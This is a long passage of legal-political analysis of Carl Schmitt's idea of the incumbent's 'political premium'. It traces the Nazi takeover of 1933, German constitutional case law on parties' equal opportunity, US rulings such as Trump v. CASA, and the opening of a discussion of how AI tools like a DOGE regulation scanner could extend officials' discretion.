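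They began at once, because Hindenburg had dissolved the Reichstag and an election was due on 5 March. A presidential decree of 4 February widened the government's power to ban newspapers and meetings. On 17 February Göring told the Prussian police to use their guns freely against enemies of the state and promised to protect officers who did. A few days later he enrolled about 50,000 men as auxiliary police, most of them from the Nazis' paramilitary organisations. A minister could lawfully appoint auxiliaries in an emergency, but it is much more doubtful that he could lawfully give one party's street fighters authority over its opponents' meetings.

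On the night of 27 February someone set fire to the Reichstag building. The police arrested a young Dutchman, Marinus van der Lubbe, inside. The government blamed a Communist conspiracy, and the next day Hindenburg signed a decree suspending all seven basic rights that Article 48 allowed him to suspend.

The president plainly had the power to suspend those rights. But the decree had no end date and gave prisoners no right to have a judge review their detention. Section 2 also let the national cabinet take over the powers of any state that failed to restore order. The preamble gave the decree's purpose as defence against Communist violence, yet the police used it against Social Democrats, journalists and clergymen. In 1935 a Berlin appeal court approved its use against a Catholic youth group, reasoning that religious division might indirectly help the Communists. These uses stretched the law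 very far, while the beatings and killings in the cellars and improvised camps of the Nazi storm troopers had no legal basis. By official count, almost 27,000 people were in "protective custody" at the end of July 1933.

### The election and the Enabling Act

On 5 March the Nazis won 43.9 percent of the vote, up from 33.1 percent in November. Their Nationalist allies won 8 percent, and together the two parties took 340 of 647 seats, giving the cabinet an ordinary parliamentary majority. The ballot was formally lawful, and even the Communists were on it. But the police had closed the Communist press, suppressed much of the Social Democratic press and arrested thousands of the opposition's campaigners, while storm troopers broke up its meetings. Nobody can say how many of the Nazis' extra votes came from this repression and how many from people who liked the new chancellor. Even with all these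 advantages, the party did not win a majority on its own.

The cabinet then used Section 2 against the states it did not yet control. Storm troopers would gather outside government buildings and demand that the swastika be flown there. Frick would find that the state could not keep order and appoint a commissioner. The Nazi party took over Bavaria in this way on 9 March, by means of a presidential decree. At Leipzig five months earlier, Schmitt had warned that a centralised party might occupy a state, and that the president might then have to step in to save the state's autonomy. When Bavaria's representative called out that Bavaria could deal with such parties itself, Schmitt replied that he hoped it would never have cause to thank God for the president's powers.

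On 23 March the Reichstag passed the Enabling Act, which allowed the cabinet to make laws by itself, including laws that departed from the constitution. The Act needed the two-thirds majorities set by Article 76, and it passed by 444 votes to 94. All 81 Communist deputies were absent because the government had arrested them or driven them into hiding, and 26 of the 120 Social Democrats were also absent. The cabinet did not declare the Communists' seats void until 31 March, in a law it made under its new powers.

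The bill would have passed even if all 107 missing deputies had come and voted no. With 538 members present, it needed 359 votes and had 85 to spare. With the other 107 there, it would have needed 430 and had 14 to spare. The yes votes of the 72 Centre deputies therefore mattered a great deal. They voted after Hitler had made them promises about the churches and the courts, in a hall that storm troopers surrounded and lined. With the 107 still absent, the bill would have passed even if the Centre had voted no, but it would have failed by six votes if the 19 deputies of the Centre's Bavarian sister party had also voted no.

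The opposition could also have blocked the vote by staying away, since Article 76 required 432 members to be present. If every Communist and Social Democrat had been absent, 15 more absentees would have been enough. The government's supporters therefore changed the Reichstag's standing orders before the vote so that members absent without permission counted as present. This got around a constitutional safeguard that standing orders could not lawfully alter, whereas the Prussian coalition had used its standing orders to stop a minority from taking office.

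The Reichsrat also had to agree, and did so unanimously. By then commissioners or Nazi-led governments controlled the states, and the national government's commissioners held Prussia's government votes. The Leipzig court had left those votes with Braun's ministers, but Hindenburg had taken them away by decree on 6 February, contrary to the judgment.

### The ban on other parties

The law of 14 July 1933 made the Nazi party the only legal party and set a penalty of up to three years in prison for maintaining or founding another. It was formally a valid use of the cabinet's new lawmaking power. By then, there was little left to forbid. Storm troopers had occupied the trade unions' offices in May, the government had banned the Social Democrats in June, and the remaining parties had dissolved themselves under threat by early July. The law made it a crime for another party to try to become the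 majority, and it gave every policeman and judge a rule for enforcing what five months of coercion had achieved.

Schmitt had feared that a party would win 51 percent and then deny other parties the chance to win power. The Nazis did this without having won a majority. Their best result in a free national election was 37.3 percent, in July 1932. The premium on holding power cannot explain how they got into office, because the president appointed their leader, but it helps explain why they then needed less than six months to shut out the other parties.

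Hitler had already tried to take power by force in Munich in November 1923. The state police fired on his marchers, and the attempt collapsed within a day. In 1933 the police were working with his men. The comparison is imperfect, because by 1933 he had millions of voters and an army leadership that did not object to him. Still, his storm troopers had been numerous and violent throughout 1932 without bringing down a government by force. They became far more dangerous once a minister could appoint them as police and ordinary policemen had orders to leave them alone. Violence contributed much to the Nazi takeover, and the premium removed the risk of engaging in it.

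### Schmitt's account after the war, and Günther's reply

After the war, Robert Kempner, an American prosecutor at Nuremberg, asked Schmitt, who was then in detention, to explain in writing why senior ministry officials had followed Hitler. As Günther recounts, Schmitt answered that the key was legality, by which he meant much the same habit of official obedience that he would describe in his 1978 essay. In a note he added later, he wrote that Hitler had used legality as his strongest weapon. He cited the extensions of the Enabling Act, which was due to lapse in 1937, as evidence that Hitler knew its importance.

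Günther objects that this portrays the officials as victims of legality and shifts the blame onto the people who had defended it. After 1945 many German lawyers claimed that legal positivism, the doctrine that a law's validity does not depend on its justice, had left their profession defenceless. Günther points out that much of the Weimar judiciary, civil service and legal academy had rejected positivism, often fiercely. The legend helped to discredit Kelsen in West Germany into the 1980s, although the Nazis had targeted him. It also suited Schmitt, who had served the regime and in 1933 had welcomed the Enabling Act as a provisional constitution for the new Germany.

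Schmitt's claim is right in one respect. The government went to considerable trouble to put its acts into legal form, often after the fact, and it probably would not have done so without some benefit. People who only had to carry out orders found them easier to obey when they cited a specific legal provision.

It fails as an excuse for the officials, because a strict legalist had plenty to object to in 1933. Hindenburg had overridden a judgment of the constitutional court. The Reichstag had counted absent members as present. Storm troopers had killed prisoners, which was murder under the criminal code. Officials who let all this pass were giving their superiors the benefit of every doubt rather than applying the law. Many also approved of what the government was doing, or wanted to keep their posts. A profession of genuine positivists would have checked more and made the premium smaller.

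### The president as guardian of the constitution

Schmitt's remedy was to entrust the constitution to the president. At Leipzig he conceded that the court was its guardian too, but only in judicial matters. He argued that a constitution also needs political decisions, and that these belonged to the president under Article 48.

Schmitt's reading of that article left the president very few limits. Vinx explains in *Carl Schmitt and the Problem of Constitutional Guardianship* that Schmitt distinguished suspending a provision from breaching it in a particular case. The president could suspend only the seven rights the article listed, and any official could then ignore them because they had no force. Although the list seems to imply that the president had to respect every other provision, Schmitt held that he could authorise breaches of them case by case, since an exception leaves the rule standing.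 Schmitt even quoted a member of the assembly that wrote the constitution who thought the article would permit the use of poison gas against unrest.

Vinx finds a double standard here. Schmitt attacked parliamentary government because a majority might trample on everyone else, then proposed an executive that could disregard the same people's rights. He also said that courts should not settle disputed questions about the constitution because doing so amounts to making the constitution, but a president who settles them does the same. In Vinx's view, Schmitt transferred the liberals' naive trust in parliament to the head of the executive.

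In 1933 Kirchheimer objected by asking who would guard the guards. On paper, the Reichstag could check the president. On 12 September 1932 it voted by 512 to 42 to revoke an emergency decree and withdraw its confidence from Papen. Papen had already laid an order dissolving the Reichstag on the table, so he treated the vote as void and stayed in office until he resigned in November. *Legality and Legitimacy* (1997), by the legal scholar David Dyzenhaus, also faults the Leipzig judges, who largely deferred to the president's view of the danger. Schmitt had warned that the premium could destroy the equal chance, but he recommended giving the largest premium to the presidency, which had the widest discretion in the state, the army to enforce its decisions and, in practice, almost nobody to correct it.

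His defenders can reply that parliament was no alternative. From July 1932 the Nazis and Communists together had a majority in the Reichstag and could bring down any government without forming one. The defence ministry's planning staff thought well of Schmitt because of his work at Leipzig (Seiberth 2001, *Anwalt des Reiches*). The planners considered dissolving the Reichstag and delaying the next election beyond the sixty days that the constitution allowed, which might have kept Hitler out of power. Presidents have sometimes stopped such movements. When armed supporters of the far-right Lapua movement gathered at Mäntsälä in Finland in early 1932, the conservative president, Pehr Evind Svinhufvud, called in the army and told the rebels over the radio to go home. They went home, and the Finnish parliament survived.

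Scheuerman (2020), in *The End of Law*, rejects the view that Schmitt was trying to save the republic. He thinks Schmitt probably hoped before 1933 for a right-wing authoritarian solution different from the Nazis', but helped to destroy Weimar democracy either way. Scheuerman credits Schmitt with seeing how much discretion vague laws leave to those who apply them. Clearer statutes and independent review would reduce that discretion, but Schmitt's remedy gave it to one man. In the title of his introduction to Schmitt's book, McCormick asks whether Schmitt was identifying the paradoxes of constitutional democracy or exploiting them. Schmitt did identify a paradox in the equal chance, but he exploits it in the second half of the book by never putting the president to the test that parliament has just failed.

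That test soon came. Hindenburg won re-election in April 1932 with 53 percent of the vote. The chronology *The Weimar Republic*, by Weimarer Republik, records that his chief supporters were the Social Democrats, the Centre and the State Party, who wanted to keep Hitler out. Three months later he removed a Prussian government made up of the same parties. Messer says one aim of that takeover was to stop the Nazis from getting the Prussian police, and in particular to keep Göring from becoming minister-president. Messer relies heavily on the historian Ernst Rudolf Huber, a former student of Schmitt's, who had reason to present the takeover kindly. Even if that was the aim, the takeover had the opposite effect. It put the Prussian police under the national government, so when Hindenburg changed chancellors in January 1933, Göring got control of them without winning a vote in the Prussian parliament.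 That same month, Hindenburg had refused to delay an election as a way of keeping Hitler out.

Hindenburg also signed the Enabling Act, after which the cabinet no longer needed his emergency decrees. Although the act expressly protected the president's powers, the cabinet passed a law on 1 August 1934, the day before Hindenburg died, merging his office with the chancellor's. Schmitt had written in 1932 that the people can only answer yes or no to a question that someone in authority puts to them. On 19 August Hitler put the merger to German voters, and almost 90 percent of the valid votes were yes.

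## Legal limits on the premium in postwar constitutional law

The West Germans who wrote the Basic Law, the constitution of 1949, had seen a government use lawful office to outlaw every other party, and they tried to prevent that from happening again. Unlike Weimar's Article 76, Article 79 of the Basic Law puts some principles, including democracy, beyond amendment. Schmitt's theory of 1928 had set similar limits. In 1968 parliament added a right to resist anyone who tries to abolish the constitutional order, if no other remedy is available. This right lets Germans appeal to something above the majority's statutes, an appeal that Schmitt's second step had ruled out.

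Article 21 matters more in ordinary politics. It provides that parties help form the people's political will and that people may found them freely. It does not mention equality, but the Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) derived from it a right to equal opportunity for parties. A party can enforce this right against a minister, the government or parliament through a procedure meant for disputes between the highest state bodies.

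### How the equal chance became a right

Lipphardt's study of the Court's case law, *Die Gleichheit der politischen Parteien vor der öffentlichen Gewalt* (1975), found that the judges gave this right its present shape but that its foundation comes mainly from the Weimar debate. The idea reached them indirectly, through two jurists, Ernst Forsthoff and Gerhard Leibholz, who wrote in 1950 that parties must have equal chances in competing with one another. Forsthoff had been Schmitt's student, and Leibholz became a judge of the new Court a year later. Neither named a source, perhaps partly because Schmitt was in disgrace at the time.

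The Court expressly relied on Forsthoff in its leading judgment of April 1952. Schleswig-Holstein had raised its electoral threshold from 5 to 7.5 percent after the Danish minority's party won about 5.5 percent, and the Court struck down the increase. German lawyers call the right *Chancengleichheit*. Lipphardt finds this word in Kirchheimer and Leites's 1933 reply to Schmitt, so the right's name comes from Schmitt's critics. Lipphardt thinks the present usage probably goes back to a 1952 essay by Hans Schneider about the Prussian rule change of April 1932.

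Schmitt had treated the equal chance as a condition that a whole political system either meets or fails, but the Court made it a standard for judging particular acts. If a state raises its threshold too far, the threshold is void, but citizens still have to obey the state's other laws.

Lipphardt thought the Court had gradually weakened the principle. At first the Court forbade the state to treat parties differently. Then it allowed exceptions, and by the 1960s it was requiring "graduated" equality, under which broadcasters gave larger parties more time for election advertisements. A new party then gets less airtime than its established rivals because it is new, so the law itself puts it at a disadvantage.

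### Leaflets, a red card and a press conference in Pretoria

During the 1976 federal election campaign, the government's press office and several ministries distributed millions of leaflets and brochures and bought magazine advertisements praising the coalition's record. The opposition Christian Democrats (CDU) sued. According to Kliegel's *Freedom of Speech for Public Officials vs. the Political Parties’ Right*, the Court held that a majority's decisions can count as everyone's only if the majority emerges from a free and open process, and that nobody may take away or curtail the minority's chance of becoming the majority. Apart from the legal vocabulary, these points are the same as Schmitt's fourth and fifth steps.

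The government lost the case in March 1977, five months after winning the election, and stayed in office. The judgment still allowed it a good deal of publicity. The German Federal Government's *Right to information* cites the same ruling for its duty to inform the public about its decisions and plans. A brochure explaining new pension rules also shows voters that the government has acted on pensions. The constitutional court of the city-state of Bremen (Staatsgerichtshof Bremen (1983)) loosened the limit further by holding that official publicity generally breaches the constitution only if obvious violations are massive and frequent.

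Later cases concerned what ministers said about particular parties. In 2014 Manuela Schwesig, the family minister, told a newspaper that the top priority must be to keep the neo-Nazi NPD out of the Thuringian parliament. In *Zur Äußerungsbefugnis von Mitgliedern der Bundesregierung* (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2014), the Federal Constitutional Court found nothing unconstitutional in this, and held that a minister may campaign like any other politician but may not use the authority or resources of the office. In another case, the court described these resources as means that political competitors do not have (Federal Constitutional Court, 2022). This is nearly the distinction between the political premium and the rest of the incumbency advantage, since a minister may benefit from being well known but not from running a ministry's website.

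The right-wing party Alternative for Germany (AfD) announced a demonstration in Berlin for 7 November 2015 under the slogan "Red card for Merkel". Three days before it, Johanna Wanka, the minister for education and research, published a press release on her ministry's website, under the federal eagle, saying that the AfD deserved the red card and was helping to radicalise society. The Bundesverfassungsgericht's final judgment, *Urteil des Zweiten Senats vom 27. Februar 2018* (2018), found that she had violated the party's right to equal opportunity. The judges held that the state must stay neutral outside election campaigns too, and that a negative official comment which might deter people from attending a rally already interferes with that right. Wanka had claimed a right to hit back at attacks on the government. The judges answered that a government may rebut criticism with facts but may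 not reply in kind, because it could then answer false claims with false claims.

The most prominent defendant was Angela Merkel. On 5 February 2020 the Thuringian parliament elected Thomas Kemmerich, a liberal, as minister-president by 45 votes to 44. In Thuringia the candidate with the most votes won the last ballot, the kind of rule that Prussia's governing parties had abolished in April 1932. The AfD's own candidate got no votes, and everyone assumed that AfD and CDU members had both voted for Kemmerich. The next day, at a press conference with South Africa's president in Pretoria, Merkel called the election unforgivable, said the result had to be undone, and spoke of a bad day for democracy. Her office and the government put her words on their websites. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's press release on the judgment, *Statement by Federal Chancellor Merkel on the election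 of the Minister-President* (2022), the Court decided by five votes to three that both the remarks and their publication had violated the AfD's right to equal opportunity.

One of the three, Astrid Wallrabenstein, wrote a dissent. She argued that voters know a chancellor is also a party politician and expect only limited neutrality from one. In her view, officials should be neutral when they administer the law, but a government need not be when it explains its politics. Her argument has force, because Merkel could have said the same words at a party meeting that evening and newspapers would have printed them. The majority's rule stops a chancellor from using the official lectern and website for such remarks, but not from benefiting from her fame. The speech cases also concern a milder advantage than the power to ban a meeting, because a press release doesn't order anyone to do anything.

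Merkel's remarks had their effect long before the judgment. Kemmerich announced his resignation the day she made them, and when the Court ruled in June 2022, she had been out of office for six months.

### Public money for parties and their foundations

Each of the larger German parties has an affiliated foundation that runs seminars, research and scholarships. In 2019 the federal government gave six of these foundations about 660 million euros, more than three times what it gave the parties themselves, according to Alpmann Schmidt's *Die staatliche Förderung politischer Stiftungen bedarf eines besonderen Parlamentsgesetzes* (2023), a case note for law students. The AfD's foundation received nothing, although the party had the third-largest group in the Bundestag.

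The Bundestag's budget committee excluded one party's foundation from federal grants by leaving it off a list in the notes to the annual budget. No statute excluded the foundation. The committee followed a practice based on a 1998 declaration, in which the five foundations then receiving grants had proposed the criteria for getting them. The Federal Constitutional Court's *State funding of political foundations must be based on a separate act* (2023) explains why this was unconstitutional. The grants help the affiliated parties spread their ideas and recruit talent, so leaving out one party's foundation interferes with equal opportunity. Parliament may do this only under a separate statute with general criteria, which people can debate before it passes. The Court did not award the foundation any money.

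Later in 2023 the Bundestag passed such a statute. To qualify, a foundation must be affiliated with a party that has entered the Bundestag as a full parliamentary group at three consecutive elections, and it must not work against the "free democratic basic order". The AfD met the first requirement in February 2025. The second remained, and it rests on an indeterminate legal concept that the interior ministry applies. The Court had forced parliament to replace an unexplained omission with a published rule, but the new rule gave discretion back to a ministry. The AfD's foundation still gained something, because it can now demand that the ministry show how the rule applies to it.

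Parliaments have the same conflict of interest whenever they legislate on elections or party finance. Radatz (2019), in *Das Recht politischer Parteien auf Chancengleichheit bei Wahlen*, a plan for a doctoral thesis in Vienna, points out that the losers are usually small and new parties with no seats. In 2019 Austria limited the donations a party can accept to 750,000 euros a year, or 1.5 million in the year a new party first stands for election. Even the higher limit makes it harder for a new party to establish itself because, unlike its rivals, it does not yet receive public subsidies. Radatz finds that Austria's constitutional court tends to leave such matters to the legislature, while the German court intervenes.

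In January 2023, for example, the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a 2018 law that had raised the annual limit on public money for all parties from 165 to 190 million euros. The Court's *Increase of the “absolute limit” applicable to state funding of political parties* (2023) notes that 216 members from three opposition groups brought the case. The two governing parties would have gained most from the increase. An article in a German law journal, *Die absolute Obergrenze der staatlichen Parteienfinanzierung als Instrument verfassungsrichterlicher Kontrolle der Politik* (2023), objects that the judges invented the limit in 1992 and kept it only so that they, not the legislature, would decide what parties receive. The political scientist Michael Koß discusses a broader charge by the jurist Florian Meinel, that the Court has been "neutralising" parliamentary majority rule. This is Schmitt's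 point that whoever polices the contest gains power over the contestants. It is partly right about money, because the constitution gives judges no way to determine whether 190 million euros is too much, whereas they can recognise that a list leaves one party out.

### A party outside the guarantee

In 2017 the Court refused to ban the NPD, finding that the party wanted to abolish the democratic order but had no realistic prospect of doing so. The same year parliament amended Article 21 so that the Court could exclude such a party from public funding, whatever its chance of success. The Bundestag, the Bundesrat (the chamber of the states) and the government applied for the NPD's exclusion in 2019, and in January 2024 the judges unanimously excluded the party, by then called Die Heimat, for six years. DW's *Top German court strips financing of extreme-right party* describes the ruling as the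 first of its kind.

The ruling had little immediate effect. The Federal Constitutional Court's *The party Die Heimat (previously NPD) is excluded from state funding* (2024) reports that the party had 3,199 members at the end of 2020 and had already lost its claim to funding because it won 0.1 percent of the vote in 2021. The ruling matters more for its reasoning, which was that the principle of democracy guarantees equal opportunity only to parties that respect fundamental democratic principles. Schmitt had set a similar limit in the passage that Brecht read out at Leipzig.

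The procedure differs from what Schmitt expected, however. In Germany the incumbents can only ask the Court to ban a party, and every official must treat that party like its rivals until the Court has ruled. The judges also required the applicants to attest that no police informants sat in the party's leadership during the case, so that the government could not use its own agents' writing as proof of the party's extremism.

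The BBC's *German court ban on state funding for Heimat* (2024) reported that people saw the ruling as a model for action against the AfD, which won 20.8 percent of the vote a year later. Because the test for funding ignores a party's prospects, the established parties could use it against a serious competitor as well as a tiny one. They would gain a great deal from winning a case against a serious competitor, and the Court would have to decide a much harder question than whether Die Heimat is a neo-Nazi party.

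### Precise rules and election bodies against discretion

German law still leaves important decisions about elections to party representatives. In August 2025 the election committee of Ludwigshafen, a city of about 170,000 people, refused to let the AfD politician Joachim Paul stand for mayor. The outgoing mayor chaired the committee, and the parties on the city council had nominated its members. State law requires a mayor to guarantee support for the free democratic basic order "at all times", and the committee doubted that Paul would. The administrative courts declined to put him on the ballot, largely because German law generally leaves such disputes until after the election. The Constitutional Court did not step in, and the city voted in September without him.

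The committee may have been right about Paul. But as in the invented newspaper ban, competitors applied a vague term and review came after the vote, this time with a candidate as the target. A more precise statute could bar only candidates whom a court has found to have taken part in specified conduct. It would let some dangerous candidates through, and the voters would have to deal with them.

A dispute over counting shows the conflict of interest even more clearly. In the February 2025 election, the party of the left-wing politician Sahra Wagenknecht missed the 5 percent threshold by fewer than 10,000 votes and demanded a recount. If it had entered the Bundestag, the coalition of Christian and Social Democrats would have lost its majority. Under the Basic Law, the Bundestag is the first to examine complaints about its own election, and the Constitutional Court rejected the party's urgent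 applications partly for that reason. The party could return to the Court only after the Bundestag rejected its complaint in December, ten months after the election.

Other countries give such decisions to people who do not stand for election. In Canada, independent commissions have drawn the federal electoral districts since the 1960s, and members of parliament may object to a map but cannot overrule it. This works only if the government does not choose the commission's members. In March 2023, India's Supreme Court ordered that the prime minister, the leader of the opposition and the chief justice should together select the country's election commissioners until parliament passed a law on the matter. The law parliament passed that December replaced the chief justice with a cabinet minister, which gave the government two of the three votes.

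### Making the government justify itself

A court can weaken the second part of the premium, the presumption of legality, by making the government justify its actions. The Federal Constitutional Court does this in cases about political parties' equal opportunity. Once a party shows that an official has treated it worse than its rivals, the government needs a constitutional reason as weighty as equal opportunity, and the measure must be suitable and necessary for that purpose.

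Merkel's lawyers offered two such reasons, the stability of her government and Germany's reputation abroad. The Federal Constitutional Court accepted both in principle and gave a chancellor wide latitude in judging what stability requires. But it required Merkel to explain plausibly why the coalition had been in danger, and she had not. The coalition parties had already agreed to meet, and the CDU's chairwoman had condemned the vote. The court reasoned that if a chancellor's own impression were enough, she could intervene in party competition almost without limit.

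A duty to give reasons works less well against many small decisions, each of which has a plausible explanation. For example, the police chief might ban twelve of twenty Communist marches and two of twenty Nazi ones. If he had chosen the fourteen marches by lot, at least twelve would have been Communist only about once in 900 draws. This does not prove bias, because the Communists may have chosen more dangerous routes, but it would be a good reason to make him explain the difference rather than defend each ban separately. The opposition would need the police's records to do this calculation.

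### Orders that wait for a court

German administrative law removes part of the third advantage by default. Since 1960 an objection or lawsuit against an official order has generally had suspensive effect, so the order does not bind the complainant until the dispute is over. The wide exceptions cover taxes and urgent police orders, and an authority may also declare any order immediately enforceable if the public interest requires it. It must then give written reasons, and a court can restore the suspension.

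Authorities that ban a demonstration nearly always declare the ban immediately enforceable, so whether the demonstration can go ahead depends on interim relief, a court order that suspends an act until its lawfulness is decided. In its 1985 Brokdorf decision, about a protest at a nuclear power plant, the Constitutional Court told judges to examine such bans with particular care at the interim stage, because winning later does little for people whose march never took place.

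Judges at that stage have little time and less evidence, so they have to choose which mistake to risk. In 1986 the American judge Richard Posner put the choice into a formula, which fits official orders if *u* is the probability that the order is unlawful, *A* the harm from enforcing an unlawful order and *B* the harm from holding up a lawful one. The judge should suspend the order if

*uA* > (1 − *u*)*B*,

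that is, if *u* is greater than *B*/(*A* + *B*).

Suppose that closing a newspaper unlawfully before an election causes 10 units of harm, and that leaving it open when the ban was lawful causes 2. The judge should suspend the ban if it is more than 17 percent likely to be unlawful. For a restaurant suspected of poisoning its customers, the harms might be 1 and 9, and the judge should leave it closed unless the order is at least 90 percent likely to be unlawful. These numbers are invented, and a judge who sympathises with the government can always find a low *A*.

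The Wanka case shows that a court can act quickly. On the day of the demonstration, three days after the press release had appeared, three judges ordered the ministry to remove it from its website, and the ministry complied. The order lapsed after a month, and the final judgment took more than two years. Without the interim order, the AfD would have received only a declaration that it had been right. The Court did not award it costs.

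### Trump v. CASA

An interim order that protects one newspaper protects all its readers. But when a government acts against thousands of people at once, the reach of an order depends on whether a court can stop the act for everyone or only for those who sue. The US Supreme Court decided this question for federal courts in Trump v. CASA on 27 June 2025.

On the first day of his second term, President Donald Trump ordered officials to stop recognising certain children born in the United States as citizens, mainly those whose parents were there unlawfully or temporarily. Judges in Maryland, Massachusetts and Washington State found that this probably violated the Fourteenth Amendment and blocked the order throughout the country. The government asked the Supreme Court only to let it apply the order to people who had not sued, not to declare the order lawful. By six votes to three, the Court held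 that such universal injunctions probably exceed the judges' powers, and limited the three injunctions to what the plaintiffs needed for complete relief.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the majority, relied mainly on history. Congress gave federal courts their power to issue injunctions in 1789, and she held that this power covers only the kinds of relief that English courts of equity gave at that time. Those courts decided between the parties before them. They could sometimes bind a larger group, but that procedure developed into the modern class action, which has safeguards that a universal injunction avoids. Barrett also mentioned practical complaints, though she did not base the decision on them. Challengers can look for a friendly judge and need to win only once to stop a policy nationwide, while the government has to win everywhere. This had hindered presidents of both parties.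 She added that a court may not exceed its own power in order to correct an executive who has done so.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting with Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought the order was so plainly unconstitutional that the government had avoided defending it. She argued that equitable remedies had always been flexible and had often protected people outside the lawsuit. She wrote that under the new rule an unlawful policy stays in force against everyone who has not sued, including those too poor or too frightened to sue. Jackson added that the executive may now violate the rights of anyone who has not yet gone to court.

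The decision enlarges the third part of the premium. Suppose officials unlawfully strike 20,000 people off the voting rolls a month before an election, and 500 of them sue and win. An order limited to the 500 leaves the other 19,500 unable to vote. An organised opposition party with lawyers would fare better than scattered individuals if it sued in its own name, because it could argue that it gets complete relief only if all its supporters can vote.

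Class actions fill some of the gap. Two weeks after the decision, a judge in New Hampshire provisionally recognised the affected children as a class and blocked the order for all of them. But a judge has to approve a class first, and the government can contest that too, which takes time.

Timing helped the incumbents again in December 2025, when the Supreme Court let Texas use a new congressional map that a federal court had blocked. The lower court had found that legislators had probably drawn the map by race. The majority thought that court had failed to presume the legislature's good faith and had intervened too close to the election, with candidates already campaigning. American courts reasonably try not to change the rules shortly before a vote because it confuses voters, but this practice also rewards a legislature for changing the rules late.

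### Insiders and lockups

John Hart Ely argued in *Democracy and Distrust* (1980) that American judges should mostly leave policy to elected politicians but should intervene when those in office block the channels of political change to stay there. Officials who owe their seats to such obstacles are the people voters should trust least to remove them, and a judge with a secure post has less to gain from keeping them.

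For example, Tennessee's constitution required new legislative districts every ten years, but the legislature drew none between 1901 and 1961, while people moved to the cities. Rural voters came to elect most of the legislators, who had no reason to end their own majority. Voters could not fix this by voting, so in 1962 the Supreme Court allowed them to sue.

Samuel Issacharoff and Richard Pildes went further in "Politics as Markets" (1998). They thought American judges looked too much at individual rights and too little at competition, the main concern in a monopoly case. They warned of partisan lockups, arrangements by which established parties protect themselves from challengers. One of their examples was Hawaii, where Democrats dominated politics and the state banned write-in votes. The Supreme Court had upheld the ban because it burdened each voter only slightly. Issacharoff and Pildes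 replied that in a one-party state the ban closed one of the few ways to challenge the people in power.

They also saw that two parties can maintain a lockup together. In 1997 the Supreme Court let Minnesota forbid a small party to nominate another party's candidate, and accepted that a state may favour a stable two-party system. Schmitt imagined one party keeping all others out of power, but two parties that take turns in office can also exclude everyone else while each keeps an excellent chance of winning the next election.

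The legal scholar Nathaniel Persily objected in 2002 that judges have no agreed standard for how much competition is enough. Chief Justice John Roberts gave a related reason in Rucho v. Common Cause (2019), writing for a five-justice majority that federal courts cannot decide whether a partisan gerrymander goes too far because the Constitution provides no measure of fairness. Justice Kagan replied in dissent that computers could generate thousands of maps from a state's own criteria, and judges could then check whether the enacted map was an extreme outlier. Much like the equal chance, her test for rigging does not depend on how often each party should win.

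### Who appoints the judges

All these limits depend on judges, who are chosen by politicians. On Schmitt's reasoning, an incumbent that can pick the judges gains control of the court along with the rest of the premium.

No single party can choose the judges of Germany's Constitutional Court on its own. The Bundestag elects half of the sixteen judges and the Bundesrat the other half, always by two-thirds majorities. The judges serve once, for at most twelve years, so they cannot hope for reappointment. However, the established parties have shared the nominations among themselves and given the AfD none, so its rivals chose every judge in its cases. The AfD still won against Wanka, Merkel and the Bundestag. This is good evidence that judges do not simply obey the parties that nominated them. It is weaker evidence of what they would do if a great deal were at stake, because the three judgments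 caused the governing parties some embarrassment and led to a new statute, but did not lose them office or any measurable number of votes.

The two-thirds rule also lets a minority obstruct. Since February 2025 the Christian Democrats, the Social Democrats and the Greens have together fallen a few seats short of two-thirds in the Bundestag. In July 2025 the coalition had to call off the election of three judges after many Christian Democrats refused to support one of them, the law professor Frauke Brosius-Gersdorf. She withdrew, and the Bundestag filled the three vacancies in September. Some months earlier, parliament had written the number of judges and their single twelve-year term into the Basic Law to protect both from a hostile majority. It left the two-thirds rule in an ordinary statute, which a simple majority can repeal.

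American justices serve for life, and a president and a bare majority of the Senate can appoint them. In CASA the six justices in the majority were Republican appointees, three of them appointed by Trump, and the three dissenters were Democratic appointees. That fits the objection, although the same rule will limit injunctions against Democratic presidents. But in December 2020 the court, with eight of the same nine justices, refused to hear Texas's attempt to throw out the results in four states that Trump had lost, and none of his three appointees acted to keep him in office.

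Poland's constitutional tribunal had far less protection. In October 2015, shortly before an election, the outgoing parliamentary majority elected five judges, two of them to seats that would fall vacant only after the new parliament had first met. The Law and Justice party won the election, put its own candidates in all five seats and, when the tribunal ruled against it in March 2016, refused to print the judgment in the official journal. Within about a year the party's appointees controlled the tribunal. The party still lost its majority in 2023. The new government faced a tribunal full of judges its opponents had chosen, and from March 2024 it too stopped printing the tribunal's judgments.

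## How AI could change each of the three advantages

Schmitt connected state power with technology in two ways. One is the "most incalculable" premium of his 1978 essay, which a party gains by presenting its programme as required by progress. Jokubaitis traces this to Schmitt's view that ideologies of progress had replaced dynastic legitimacy. A government could use AI this way today by telling citizens that the country will fall behind its rivals unless they accept new government powers. But opponents can dispute this justification like any other.

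Schmitt had written about machines as instruments of power much earlier, in a February 1933 essay on the total state. He argued that technology, including new weapons, radio and film, had given every modern state means of power so strong that nobody could yet foresee their effects. He thought even a liberal state had to control radio and film, because no state could leave such means of shaping mass opinion to an opponent. According to *The Total State in Carl Schmitt*, he called a state total "out of weakness" if social conflict had overwhelmed it. He wanted to replace it with a state modelled on the Nazi one, which would be total in its energy and would take over these technical means and use them against its enemies.

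Papen's government brought German broadcasting under state control in 1932, and in the campaign of February 1933 Hitler's cabinet kept the opposition parties off the air. Radio could carry a minister's voice into millions of homes, but AI can search statutes and decide cases. It may therefore change the political premium itself: the discretion to say what vague laws mean, the presumption that official acts are legal, and the power to enforce them at once.

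### Finding old powers and judging everyone

An official who wants to use a vague power first has to know that it exists. The Brennan Center for Justice, a research institute in New York, has counted well over a hundred statutory powers that become available when an American president declares a national emergency. Human lawyers can find such powers. In March 2025 President Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act of 1798, which earlier presidents had used only in declared wars. He classified a Venezuelan gang's activities as an invasion, and the government flew more than 130 men to a prison in El Salvador before most of them could see a judge.

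Language models let officials search the law for usable powers with little work. In July 2025 the Washington Post reported that DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, had built an AI tool to go through about 200,000 federal regulations and pick out those that no statute required. The housing department had used it to reach decisions on more than 1,000 sections in under two weeks, although an employee said it had misread some of them. The tool was built to find rules to repeal, but officials could use the same kind of search to find powers. A mayor or a district police chief would gain more from this than a national ministry, which may gain little because it has always had skilled lawyers.

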